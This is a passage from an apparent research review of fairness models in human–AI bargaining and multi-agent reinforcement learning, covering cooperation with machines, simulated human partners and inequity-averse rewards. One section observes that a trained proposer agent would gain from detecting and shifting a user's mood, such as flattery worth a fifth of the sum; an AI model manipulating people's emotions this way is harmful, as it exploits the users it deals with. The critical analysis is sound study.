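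A coordination game instead removes guilt as a motive. In the one Dvorak and colleagues used, two players each picked one of five planets, and both earned more if their picks matched. Neither player could end up ahead, so a fair person and a selfish one should choose alike. Yet the share who picked the most popular planet fell from 69 percent with a human partner to 60 percent with ChatGPT, presumably because people were less sure what ChatGPT would choose. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where guilt and expectations can both matter, fell from 56 to 49 percent. ChatGPT cooperated every time, so anyone who expected it to defect was wrong.

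*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 participants in Japan with 604 from an earlier study in the United States. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game. In the trust game, the first player could take 30 points for each player or let the second player choose between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player. Americans said they expected similar levels of cooperation from human and AI partners, but they cooperated less with the AI. They felt bad about exploiting people but not machines, so guilt explains the difference better than expectations do. Participants had been told that the AI was being developed to reason like a human, which may be why expectations differed less than they did with ChatGPT.

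Participants in Japan cooperated equally with people and machines and felt much the same about exploiting either. A β measured with machine partners in one country may therefore not apply in another.

Norms are harder to isolate. When von Schenk and colleagues sent a machine's earnings to a person, β was still about 0.1 lower than when participants faced a person directly. This could reflect a different norm or a sense of distance from the recipient. In 2026, Niszczota and Antoniou used a more direct method, asking people which actions are appropriate towards each kind of partner. Godazgar and colleagues cite their work as evidence that people may judge an AI's offers as less appropriate even when the AI acts for a person.

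Mistaken expectations could still explain why the gap lasted ten rounds, even though every "AI" was a person and players had time to learn how it behaved. If a player makes a low offer because they expect the AI to accept it, the person behind the label may accept to avoid being left out of the deal, which confirms the player's expectation.

The conditions under which the gap shrinks also suggest that more than guilt is involved. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect for partners that people assume to be machines, and *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* describes language-model agents that overcame the bias by behaving fairly. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, the gap vanished when participants did not know whether they faced a person or ChatGPT, even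 though they expected others to delegate often. Values of α and β fitted to human partners may therefore work reasonably well for an agent whose identity is unclear, but they become less reliable once its identity is disclosed.

### When people know they are training an AI

A designer could avoid some of these problems by collecting new data from people who face a machine, but telling them what the data is for can change how they behave. In the first of two experiments in the 2023 study by Treiman and colleagues, about half of 213 participants learned that their responses to ultimatum offers would train an AI that they would meet in a later session. They rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the other participants did. All participants received 5 percent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen.

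These participants might have rejected unfair offers only to get better offers for themselves later. The second experiment therefore added a group whose choices would train an AI that only other people would meet. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as those training an AI for themselves, and both groups did so more often than participants who had heard nothing about training. Some in the added group may still have hoped that others would do the same for them. The researchers also did not explain how the AI would learn, so participants had to guess what effect a rejection would have.

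In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) found the same shift across five studies. Participants who had trained an AI kept rejecting more offers when they returned for another session, even though they knew their choices would no longer be used for training. Designers therefore can't assume that people will return to their usual behaviour as soon as training ends.

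If a designer fits a stand-in to such data, its α will be too high for ordinary bargaining, and the agent will learn to offer more than it needs to. As shown earlier, the agent usually loses little by offering slightly too much. But if the agent keeps learning from its users after release, and they know it, the stricter behaviour may be the right one to model. The data should come from people who have been told the same things as the agent's eventual users.

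### Which parameter to refit

The guilt parameter, β, is the first to refit because it changes most consistently when people face a machine. Results from von Schenk and colleagues suggest a value of about 0.25 when the agent clearly earns money for a person, and close to zero when people believe that nobody benefits or don't know who does. These are averages from one online sample, so they are only a starting point.

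In the trust game that Karpus and colleagues used, a second player shares only if β is above 0.3, because keeping the 100 points has a utility of 100 − 100β and sharing has a utility of 70. An agent playing first would learn to always trust a single stand-in with a β of 0.35, the average with human partners, because it would always share, and to take the safe 30 points if the stand-in's β were 0.25, because it would never share. Real people vary, and trusting them earns more than 30 points on average only if more than three in seven share. The designer therefore needs to know how many people have a β above 0.3 when their partner is a machine, as well as the average β.

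The case for changing α is weaker, because results on how people respond to machine proposers conflict even on the direction of the effect. The designer of an agent that makes offers could start with acceptance rates from human bargaining and check them against how people respond to offers they know come from a machine.

Even well-measured values of α and β would leave out part of the behaviour. People who change their choice in the planet game aren't showing a change in either parameter, so expectations need their own model. The formula also can't easily explain why responders became more willing to accept a low offer when the machine's earnings might go to another person. A designer could fit a lower α to that situation, but this would represent concern for a bystander as a lack of envy. The stand-in would then probably accept low offers too often when the person who benefited had also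 chosen the offer.

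## Simulations in which a model plays the human

Researchers can use a fairness model to run a bargaining experiment without human participants, with one program proposing and another responding in a person's place. Several such studies report that agents learned fair or human-like behaviour. The behaviour they learned depended heavily on the model of the person, which ranged from the Fehr–Schmidt formula to a single fixed number.

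### The Fehr–Schmidt formula as the other player

The approach goes back at least to the 2008 study by de Jong and colleagues. Their agent, which compares two demands in each round and moves towards the better one, is called a continuous action learning automaton. It keeps a bell curve over possible demands, with centre μ and width σ. One of the two demands is the centre and the other is a random draw x from the curve. Their rewards, r(μ) and r(x), determine how the centre moves:

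new μ = μ + λ · [(r(x) − r(μ)) / σ] · [(x − μ) / σ]

λ is the learning rate, set to 0.05. A similar rule adjusts the width, which shrinks over time so that the agent settles down.

Suppose the agent's demands start centred on 50 out of 100, with a width of 5, and it draws a demand of 55. With the study's β of 0.3, this demand has a utility of 55 − 0.3 × 10 = 52, compared with 50 for an equal split. The centre moves up by 0.05 × (2/5) × (5/5) = 0.02. Thousands of such steps move it towards 72.7, the highest demand that a responder with α = 0.6 will accept.

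Near that point, a rejection can cause the large jumps described earlier. If the centre is 72.72, the width is 0.01 and the responder rejects a draw of 72.73, the reward falls from about 59 to zero. The rule then lowers the demand by about 295, to well below zero. With the researchers' cap, which limits the first fraction to between −1 and 1, the demand would fall by only 0.05. The cap wasn't needed when a single automaton faced a fixed responder, but it was when several automata learned at once.

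In the larger ultimatum games, every player except the last takes a share in turn, and the last gets what remains. Any player whose utility is negative can cancel the deal. With n players, the worst-off player accepts no less than α / (αn + n − 1) of the total.

| Players | Smallest acceptable share of 100 | Last player's average share | Average share of each other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 72.3 |
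| 3 | 15.8 | 18.0 | 41.0 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 13.0 | 29.0 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 2.2 | about 1.0 |

With three players, the first could have kept roughly two thirds without provoking a rejection. Instead, the first two raised their demands together until the last player had little left to lose, and after that neither could gain unless the other gave way. De Jong and colleagues point out that most people don't exploit the other players either, and say this makes the result more "human". But a β of 0.3 is too low to make either agent share voluntarily, and the equal shares came from two identical programs learning at the same speed.

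The standard for success was also loose in the larger games. A run counted as successful if the agents found and kept a division that nobody rejected. With 100 players, an equal share is 1 and the smallest acceptable share is 0.4, so very different divisions would pass.

The same agents played the Nash bargaining game, in which everyone claims a share at the same time and nobody gets anything if the claims exceed the total. Agents claimed 48.2 each in groups of two and 9.8 each in groups of ten, close to the even split that people usually choose. The pairs never used their right to reject an unequal deal. Without that right, groups of three or four still ended up with nearly equal shares, and they kept a valid agreement in 93 percent of runs. The game is therefore a weak test of whether the model's rejection threshold is realistic.

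De Jong and colleagues compared their agents with the formula's predictions and relied on earlier research for the claim that the formula matches people. In the two-player ultimatum game, the agent came within half a point of the prediction. It matched people less closely, offering about 28 percent of the sum, whereas human proposers offer 40 percent on average.

### A fixed number as the other player

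A follow-up paper, *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game* (De Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls, 2014), replaced the formula with a fixed rule. It put learning agents in a network with "simulated human players" who always offered 4.5 out of 10 and refused anything less. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, such a responder has an envy parameter α of 4.5, higher than that of the most envious type in their 1999 distribution.

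Without these fixed players, the learners' offers fell to about 0.01. The researchers attribute this to a quirk of the learning rule, which lowered offers more easily than it raised them. Even when 30 percent of the players were fixed, the whole population's average offer was only 2.6 to 2.9.

The average reached 4.45 when players could also leave a partner whose offers were too low and connect to one of that partner's contacts. The chance of leaving grew with the gap between the two players' standards. For example, a player who wanted 4.5 had a 35 percent chance of trying to leave a partner who offered 1.

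The comparison suggests that being able to choose partners can help a fair norm spread. It is not evidence that people consider 4.5 fair, because the researchers chose that number. If the fixed players had offered and demanded 2, the learners would presumably have learned to offer 2.

### A responder with moods

Nobandegani and colleagues took their simulated responder from psychology. It samples a few possible outcomes to estimate the average difference in utility between the offer and the expected amount, and accepts if the estimate is positive. It weights losses more heavily than gains of the same size. A negative mood strengthens this loss aversion and a positive mood weakens it.

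The proposer learns by Thompson sampling, the counting method outlined at the start. If a responder has accepted an offer S times and rejected it F times, the program draws a random estimate of the chance of acceptance from a Beta(S + 1, F + 1) distribution, whose average is (S + 1) / (S + F + 2). It then multiplies the estimate by the money the proposer would keep.

Suppose a responder has accepted an offer of 40 percent in 8 rounds out of 10 and an equal split in all 10. The average estimates of the probability of acceptance are 0.75 and 0.92, which make the offers worth 45 and 45.8 out of 100 to the proposer. These values are so close that the agent will keep trying both. After 100 rounds of each with the same acceptance rates, the values are 47.6 and 49.5. The estimates also vary much less, so the agent will usually offer half.

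The trained agents offered 50 percent to a responder in a neutral mood, 60 percent to one in a negative mood and 40 percent to one in a positive mood, but nobody tested the agents with people.

The 60 percent offer is doubtful. A Fehr–Schmidt responder would never require it, since it accepts an equal split at any value of α. Nobandegani and colleagues cite experiments in which people in a bad mood reject low offers more often, but also note that people almost always accept half. An agent trained this way might therefore give an upset person more than it needs to. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the agent could change its offer only in steps of 10 percentage points, and each mood moved it by one step.

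Nobandegani and colleagues describe these differences as rational adaptation, which is accurate if the goal is to earn money, but they are harder to call fair. The agent gives a cheerful responder less because that person is less likely to object. In a 2023 version of the paper, Nobandegani and colleagues treat emotions as feedback and give the example of a friend whose sadness signals that we should offer support. But the agent offers an upset responder more because it would otherwise lose the deal. If sadness made people give in more easily, the same agent would learn to offer sad people less.

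Each agent faced only one mood during training, so none learned to recognise a mood or change it. An agent that could do both would have a strong incentive to do so, because in this model the agent keeps 60 percent of the sum with a cheerful responder and 40 percent with an upset one. Flattery before an offer could therefore be worth a fifth of the sum. The 2023 version also suggests that cognitive models could help train agents for individual users. With the same reward, such an agent would learn how little each user would accept in each mood.

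### Simulated people who copy success

The studies above ask what an agent learns from a simulated person. Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, ask what simulated people learn from agents. Their model has 100 human proposers, who offer either 50 or 10 percent of the sum, and 100 human receivers, who demand at least 50 or at least 10 percent. From time to time, a simulated person compares their earnings with those of another player in the same role, who may be an AI, and decides whether to copy that player:

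P(copy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (other's earnings − own earnings)))

The number k measures how much earnings affect whom people copy. When k is close to zero, people copy almost at random. When it is large, they almost always copy those who earn more and ignore those who earn less. In rare cases, people also switch strategy at random, while the AI agents never change theirs.

These simulated people have no envy, guilt or anger. Song and colleagues, citing Fehr and Schmidt, suggest that strict AI receivers work so well because they exploit people's aversion to having less than others. The simulation can't support that explanation because it doesn't include this aversion.

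Without AI agents, the population usually ends up with low offers and low demands. AI receivers that refuse anything below half make low offers less profitable and give human receivers a strict example to copy. One such AI was enough to bring all 200 simulated people to fair offers and fair demands when k was 0.1, but it took about 58 when k was 100.

The copying rule helps to explain the difference. If every human proposer offers 10 percent, a lenient receiver earns 0.1 per game and a strict AI earns nothing. At k = 0.1, a lenient receiver who looks at the AI still copies it 49.75 percent of the time. People therefore switch between the two strategies almost at random, while the AI never changes its strategy, so they tend to end up with the AI's. At k = 100, the chance of copying the AI is about 1 in 22,000. The result for a single AI therefore depends on people almost ignoring what they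 earn. Under the same conditions, an AI that always accepted 10 percent would probably pull people towards low demands.

AI proposers that offered half to everyone worked less well because they paid strict and lenient receivers the same amount, so receivers had no reason to become strict. Song and colleagues then tried AI proposers that offered half only to receivers who would refuse anything less, and 10 percent to the rest. At k = 100, about eight of these were enough to make both groups fair. This result assumes that the AI always knows in advance what each person will accept. Across a wide range of other settings, these proposers produced almost complete fairness in only about half of cases.

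An earlier model gives a reason to be careful with tailored offers like this. In *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents*, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2023) also simulated people who copy successful others, but each person played both roles and could choose from a continuous range of offers and demands. The AI agents tried to offer each person the minimum that person would accept, which rewarded people for demanding more.

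Their model has three possible outcomes. Everyone may become fairer, or everyone may end up making and accepting the lowest offers. In the third outcome, people's demands rise above what other people offer, so they make deals with the AI agents but reject every offer from each other. Which outcome occurs depends partly on how people behave at the start and partly on how the AI agents respond to offers. The researchers could avoid the third outcome by making the agents stricter.

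In one model, tailored offers are the most efficient route to fairness, while in the other they can stop people from dealing with each other. A likely reason is that the models let people change their offers by different amounts. Cimpeanu and Stewart's analysis assumes that people adjust their offers a little at a time, and a slightly higher offer is useless if the other person still rejects it. In the model by Song and colleagues, a proposer can jump from 10 to 50 percent. Neither study measured how real people change their offers, so there is no good basis for choosing between the two predictions.

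### Bots kept back for testing

Most of these simulations test the agent with the same kind of partner it learned from. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of tests in which agents can practise without limit in a simple video game but are then tested with bots they have never encountered. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the set to more than 50 games and 250 tests.

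The designers first choose the behaviour they want a bot to show. In the game Clean Up, players earn rewards by harvesting berries, which grow poorly unless someone cleans the river, and one bot cleans only if others are cleaning. The designers train each basic behaviour with its own reward, then link the behaviours with if-then rules. They check each bot in 10 to 30 games with other bots.

These tests reveal weaknesses that don't show up in training scores. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents to maximise the average reward of their whole group. In a game where cooperation is rewarded only if the partner also cooperates, some of these agents did well with one another but scored close to random play in the tests. They had met only cooperators in training, so bots that did not cooperate could exploit them. But in Clean Up, only agents trained on group reward did significantly better than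 random play.

Test scores can also be misleading. Agapiou and colleagues found that an agent making random moves scored higher than every trained agent in one cooking test because it stayed out of the way of competent bots.

Both papers suggest that the bots' earnings may indicate how an agent would affect people. This is a useful addition because an agent can score well by taking from its partners. But testing with new bots only shows whether an agent has adapted too closely to its training partners. If neither group ever refuses a deal out of anger, the test cannot show how the agent copes with someone who does.

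### Judging an agent by the model that trained it

These studies are circular because the researchers' assumptions about people determine both what the agents experience and what counts as success. If an agent trained with a Fehr–Schmidt responder learns to make the predicted offer, the learning method works. The agent could also have passed with α = 0.1, by offering about 8 percent, or with α = 4, by offering about 44 percent.

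In the two ultimatum studies, one agent learned to offer 28 percent and the other 50 percent, yet both papers present their results as consistent with human fairness. The simulated responders also respond differently to the same offer. De Jong and colleagues' responder always accepts 30 percent. The neutral responder in the other study must reject it at least 29 percent of the time, because otherwise the agent would have earned more by offering 30 percent than by offering half. Neither simulation can show which responder is more realistic.

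Language models often play the customer in tests of AI customer service agents. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people take the customer's role in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated customers were too cooperative, volunteered information early and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake, which made the agent look more successful than it was with people. On a 100-point scale of similarity to real users, the best simulator scored 76, while different groups of people scored about 93 when compared with each other.

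In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate rose from 67 to 76 percent when they replaced one simulated customer with another. With Americans instead of a simulated customer, the agent succeeded only 39 percent of the time on tasks it had completed in three of five simulated runs, and 31 percent of the time on tasks it had failed in all five. Chance may explain part of the gap between 0 and 31 percent, since an agent that fails a task five times in a row can still succeed on the sixth.

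The simulations were also more accurate for some people than for others, with an average error of about 12 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. These simulators are language models and the tasks don't involve dividing money, so the figures don't carry over to fairness formulas. The equivalent mistake in bargaining would be a simulated responder that accepts too many low offers.

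Simulations are still useful for questions that don't depend on the model being right about people. They can show whether a learning method copes with sudden rejections, as de Jong and colleagues' work did. They can also disprove a general claim. Cimpeanu and Stewart's model shows that tailoring offers to people's demands does not always lead to fairness. That result holds even if real people never behave like the simulated ones.

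Designers can also make the test less circular by training an agent with one model and testing it with another. The agent that de Jong and colleagues trained kept about 72 percent of the sum when it played with the responder model it was trained on. If it made the same offer to the mixed population that Fehr and Schmidt assumed in 1999, 40 percent of responders would refuse, and it would earn about 43 percent on average, compared with 60 percent for the best possible offer. This check needs no human participants and would show a designer that the agent's offer is too low for many plausible partners.

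## Simulations in which fairness is the agent's own reward

Researchers can use the fairness formula as an agent's own reward, which removes the need to simulate a person. They put several learning agents in a game together, reward each one with its Fehr–Schmidt utility instead of its raw score, and see whether the group cooperates. Much of this work builds on the 2018 study by Hughes and colleagues, who wanted both to explain human cooperation and to build agents that can cooperate.

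### Guilt, envy and two games about apples

As explained earlier, Hughes and colleagues adapted the formula to long games by comparing running totals instead of final payoffs. If rᵢ(t) is the reward that agent i receives at step t, its running total is:

eᵢ(t) = γλ · eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

Here γλ is a number below 1 that makes older rewards fade. With N agents, each agent then learns from this reward:

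uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − (α / (N − 1)) · Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − (β / (N − 1)) · Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

The program repeats the calculation at every step and shows every agent the running totals of all the others.

Hughes and colleagues tested this reward in two video games in which five agents collect apples worth one point each. Cleanup, the river-cleaning game mentioned earlier, is a public goods problem. Apples grow in a field while waste builds up in a river some distance away. Apples grow more slowly as the waste increases, and above a certain level they stop growing. Each episode starts just past that level, so nobody can earn anything until someone leaves the field to clean the river. Cleaning brings no reward, and a free rider can stay in the field and eat the apples that grow as a result.

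In Harvest, the agents share a supply of apples that they can use up. An apple grows back only if there are others within two squares. The chance of regrowth is 5 percent per step with three or more apples in that range and 0.5 percent with one. An agent gains a point by taking the last apple in a patch, but nothing will grow there for the rest of the 1,000-step episode.

Agents in both games can also fine each other, which costs the agent that imposes the fine 1 point and its target 50.

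Agents with purely selfish rewards did badly in both games. In Cleanup, when all five agents had the guilt term, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste and the group earned far more. Envy did not help. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, while envy helped a lot, even when only one of the five agents had it. The envious agent fined those that took too much, and the others learned to take less.

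Hughes and colleagues give a simplified argument for why guilt leads an agent to cooperate only when enough others already do. Suppose that, in the short run, defecting earns d and cooperating earns a smaller amount, c. If x out of N agents cooperate, a defector is ahead of the group's average by (d − c)x/N. With a weight of β on that lead, defecting is worth d − β(d − c)x/N, which is less than c only if x is greater than N/β. In a group of 100 with a weight of 2, more than 50 agents would have to be cooperating already. A weight above 1 is possible here because the running total penalises the same lead many times. In Cleanup, several agents learn to cooperate early in training. In Harvest, they first learn to eat as fast as they can, so there are too few cooperators for guilt to have much effect.

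Envy works by giving agents a reason to fine whoever is ahead, but the fines are wasteful. Suppose an agent with α = 5 and three others each have a running total of 0, while a fifth has 10. The agent's envy penalty at that step is (5/4) × 10 = 12.5 points. If it fines the leader, its own total falls to −1 and the leader's to −40. It is now one point behind each of the other three, for a penalty of 3.75. The agent has given up 1 point to cut its penalty by 8.75, but the group has lost 51 points, equal to 51 apples. Hughes and colleagues call the cooperation in Harvest "grossly inefficient" because fines consumed so much of what the group earned.

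In another experiment, the fairness penalties arrived late and the benefit disappeared. RL agents find it hard to connect an action with a consequence hundreds of steps later. Without the delay, the penalties arrive as soon as one agent pulls ahead, long before the apples run out, which gives the agents an early warning. The fairness term therefore works at least partly by helping the agents learn, and a different signal with the same timing might work as well. This makes the result less useful for explaining human cooperation, since people can often foresee that a shared resource will run out.

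### Values chosen for cooperation

Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an envy weight of α = 5 and a guilt weight of β = 0.05, which they found by trying many combinations. Estimates from experiments with people average about 0.47 for envy and 0.33 for guilt. The numbers are not directly comparable, because running totals penalise the same gap repeatedly. In the earlier example, where a total keeps 95 percent of its value at each step, the agents' values correspond to roughly α = 100 and β = 1 in a one-off game. With or without this adjustment, the best envy weight was 100 times the best guilt weight, while in people the average envy parameter is about 1.4 times the average guilt parameter.

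In a video-game version of the dictator game, agents with a guilt term gave up some of their own apples to a neighbour, which selfish agents never did. This resembles human behaviour only in its direction. An agent can cooperate well and still be a poor model of a person. Anyone who used the Harvest agents as stand-ins for people would be training other agents with partners that impose a 50-point fine for a small lead.

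### Exploitation, and an evolutionary reply

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilt-driven agents can be exploited. A free rider in Cleanup eats the apples that others make possible, and the guilt term has no effect on cleaners who have fallen behind. A designer who controls every agent in a system can avoid this by giving them all the same reward, but agents that deal with strangers don't have that protection.

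Evolutionary models suggest that inequity aversion can do better than this among selfish players. Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* simulates pairs of players who divide 10 units in each of 50 rounds. Both players demand 2.5, 5 or 7.5 at the same time, and neither gets anything if the demands total more than 10. Selfish players care only about their own share. Inequity-averse players value their own share minus a quarter of the gap between the two shares, whoever is ahead (α = β = 0.25). All players start with random beliefs about their partner and revise them by counting the partner's past demands.

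| Player | Average total with a selfish partner | Average total with an inequity-averse partner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 228 | 223 |
| Inequity-averse | 236 | 234 |

The inequity-averse players earned more with either kind of partner. If players who earn more have more descendants or imitators, inequity aversion should spread until everyone has it. It did in 990 of 1,000 simulated populations of 200, and the ten exceptions all began with very few inequity-averse players.

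Inequity-averse players have an advantage because they are less willing to give in. A selfish player who expects a partner to demand either 5 or 7.5 settles for 2.5 once the chance of 7.5 exceeds 50 percent. An inequity-averse player settles only when that chance exceeds about 71 percent, because accepting 2.5 would also mean getting less than the partner. Two inequity-averse players also reach an agreement sooner, after 2.8 rounds on average instead of 6.1, so they waste less.

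The result comes from a narrow setting in which the population contains only two types and everyone's success depends on this one game. The advantage almost vanished when the possible demands were 4, 5 and 6, and it also depends on players learning over many rounds. Torsell cites a 2023 model by Kim and Lee in which inequity aversion spreads if players know their partner's type, but not reliably if they are uncertain.

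A more basic difficulty is that this game lets each player veto an unequal division, and Cleanup does not. In Cleanup, an agent that stops cleaning in protest loses its own apples too, and a free rider can wait for someone else to clean. The evolutionary argument therefore supports agents that resist bad deals, a behavior that comes mostly from the envy term. It gives little support to the guilt-driven agents that Hughes and colleagues described as exploitable.

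### Learning without seeing other agents' rewards

The formula also requires information an agent would rarely have outside a simulation. A negotiator can see what the other side receives but not how much they value it, and competing companies have little reason to share their agents' reward signals.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, tested whether agents can do without access to each other's rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies the same predictor to what another agent sees and does. An agent that has earned a point by eating an apple therefore credits others with a point when they eat one. The researchers also added an estimate of what each agent is about to earn, so that an agent cleaning the river gets credit for the apples that will soon grow.

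They compared this with the original method and with an altruistic reward, which rises with the average earnings of the other agents. The table shows average points per episode over eight training runs. There were five agents in Cleanup and seven in Harvest.

| Reward | Cleanup, whole group | Cleanup, poorest agent | Harvest, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 | 211 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 96 | −1,935 |
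| Inequity aversion, estimated rewards and look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 271 |
| Altruism, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 |
| Altruism, estimated rewards | 1,286 | 83 | 416 |

In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards and the look-ahead did better than inequity-averse agents that knew the true rewards. True rewards make an agent that has just eaten seem much better off than one that is cleaning, so a strong guilt term teaches agents to stop eating. In preliminary runs with a strong term, they harvested nothing, so the researchers used a weak one. The look-ahead credits the cleaner with future apples, which removes most of the apparent gap between the two agents. It probably matters more than the estimates, since adding it doubled what the inequity-averse agents earned in Cleanup.

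The Harvest result for inequity aversion with true rewards shows the same problem of waste in a more extreme form, since only fines can push a group's total below zero. The average is very uncertain (the 95 percent interval is plus or minus 4,576), so some runs must have gone far worse than others, but a designer could not rely on a reward that sometimes leads to such a collapse. The agents with estimated rewards avoided it partly because the researchers chose a weaker envy term for them.

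Altruism with true rewards produced the most apples in Cleanup, but the two poorest agents did 96 percent of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. With inequity aversion and estimated rewards, each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples, and the total harvest was only 12 percent lower. Inequity aversion can therefore even out work as well as income, at least when the agents have a good view of each other.

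The inequity-averse agents need extensive information about one another. During training, each agent receives everything the others observe and do, but not their rewards. When Mohamed and colleagues limited each agent's view to the area around it, the inequity-averse agents stopped cooperating. The look-ahead that had helped them became inaccurate for positions on parts of the map they could not see, so they reacted to inequalities that did not exist. Altruistic agents that used the estimates in a different part of the learning rule kept cooperating.

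### Different roles and different needs

Equal payoffs are a questionable goal when agents have unequal opportunities. *Fairness over Equality* describes a version of Harvest in which five agents earn 0.5 points per apple and five earn 1.5. With the inequity-averse reward, the low earners fell behind however they behaved, and the resulting penalties led them to stop moving. The high earners then took the remaining apples. With a related reward based on the ratio between an agent's earnings and everyone else's, the low earners kept playing but used their beams to put the high earners out of the game for a while, which narrowed the gap without getting anyone more apples.

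The proposed remedy is to judge each agent's payoff against the range of payoffs it could receive. For example, one prisoner might face a sentence of 0 to 3 years and another, who has a prior conviction, 5 to 8 years. If the second betrays the first, the victim serves 3 years and the betrayer 5. On a scale from each prisoner's worst outcome (0) to their best (1), the betrayer scores 1 and the victim 0. This scale correctly shows who took advantage of whom, whereas comparing the sentences directly would suggest that the betrayer is worse off. In the simulations, agents with rescaled payoffs cooperated more, and low earners no longer singled out high earners.

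The rescaling uses the highest and lowest running totals an agent has had so far in place of its true limits, so an agent that has never had more than two apples counts as doing perfectly well with two. If a designer applied the same rule to people, it would underestimate the needs of those who had always had little.

Differences in what agents value cause another problem. Mohamed and colleagues ran a version of Cleanup in which two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 points and the others at 1. Whatever reward the agents learned from, those two agents ate about as many apples as the rest and finished with about twice the points. Equal payoffs would require giving them half as many apples, which would penalise them for enjoying apples more. Equal numbers of apples seem fairer to many people, but would count as inequality under the formula.

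### Adding altruism, or changing how agents learn

One alternative keeps a concern for equality but adds direct concern for others. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, a paper written for a 2022 conference, uses this formula for two players:

U = [w · x^q + (1 − w) · y^q]^(1/q)

In this formula, x is the agent's own future earnings, y is the other agent's, and w is the weight on x. When q = 1, U is the weighted total of x and y. As q falls, U gives more weight to whichever is smaller. U rises whenever both agents earn more, so the agent never prefers a deal that is worse for both, whereas an agent with the Fehr–Schmidt reward sometimes does.

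In a two-agent version of Cleanup where attempts to clean failed half the time, pairs of agents with this reward earned a combined 0.31 points per step, compared with 0.14 for inequity-averse pairs and 0.12 for selfish ones. Both agents cleaned regularly in nine of ten runs with this reward, but in only two with inequity aversion. In Harvest, agents with the new reward earned 0.72, compared with 0.43 for inequity-averse agents, although this comparison used a single random seed. Selfish agents earned 0.49 there, so inequity aversion did worse than no social term.

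These agents are also far more generous than people. With the values used in Cleanup (w = 0.3 and q = 0.2), an agent playing the dictator game would give away about 74 percent of the money, whereas people typically give away between 20 and 28 percent. This generosity suits a closed group of identical agents, but a selfish partner could exploit it very easily. According to the paper, the agents also tend not to punish free riders.

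*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) leaves the reward unchanged and changes how agents learn from it. Many RL programs improve an agent by following a gradient, the direction in which small changes to its internal settings raise a score fastest. This method computes one gradient for the agent's own earnings and another for the group's average. If the two gradients conflict, the program follows the gradient of whichever score is lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other score.

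Suppose an agent has two settings. Its own earnings rise fastest when the settings change in the direction (2, 0), and the group's average rises fastest in the direction (−1, 1). If the agent is poorer than average, the program changes the settings in the direction (1, 1). For small steps, this raises the agent's earnings and leaves the group's average unchanged. If the agent is richer than average, the program instead raises the group's average without reducing the agent's earnings. Kim and Sycara prove that the gap between the agent's earnings and the group's average closes if conflicts keep recurring during training, but they acknowledge that this may not happen in practice.

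They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and higher when earnings are less equal. In a coin-collecting game where 15 of every 16 coins belonged to one player, their method scored 0.010 and inequity aversion scored 0.122. In a four-agent version of Cleanup, their method scored 0.223 and inequity aversion 0.536. Inequity aversion was slightly more equal in Harvest, at 0.087 compared with 0.093, but its agents earned less, so choosing by the Gini coefficient alone would have favored the poorer group. The results are averages of four training runs. The method requires agents to share their rewards with each other.

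### Setting the amount of guilt from human data

All of these studies set the strength of the social term by hand or by searching for a value that gave good results. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) tried to estimate it from human data. They used public data from a brain-imaging experiment in which 40 participants chose between a safe payment and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes. Sometimes the choice also applied to a partner, and sometimes the partner chose for both. Participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100 every few rounds.

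Mehta and Shah estimated that a partner's bad result lowered participants' happiness by 1.118 points more when the participant had made the choice. They used this number as the weight on guilt in an agent's reward. After a risky choice, the agent loses 1.118 times the amount by which the partner's result falls short of the lottery's average. Unlike guilt in the Fehr–Schmidt formula, this penalty applies even if the agent does as badly as its partner.

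In the simulated lotteries, the bad result was typically about 15 below the average and occurred half the time, so the expected penalty is 1.118 × 15 / 2, or about 8.4. An agent should therefore take the lottery only if its average payoff exceeds the safe payment by roughly that much. The trained agents chose the safe payment 45.9 percent of the time, close to the 48.4 percent of people choosing for themselves and a partner. With weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, agents chose the safe payment 10, 15 and 40 percent of the time.

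The match may well be luck, though it looks impressive because the weight came from happiness ratings and the test from choices. The standard error of the estimate was 7.39, so the data are compatible with anything from about −13 to 16. There is also no obvious reason why one point of happiness should equal one unit of money in the agent's reward. Each weight was used in only one training run. The paper describes its method as neurally grounded, but the calculation used only the participants' choices, outcomes and ratings, not their brain scans.

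Even so, this is the only one of these studies that set an agent's reward from measurements of people, and none of the studies had people play with the trained agents. The results come only from groups of programs, so no agent had to win the cooperation of a person who might resent a fine, take advantage of a generous partner or refuse to do the cleaning.

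## Trials of trained agents with people

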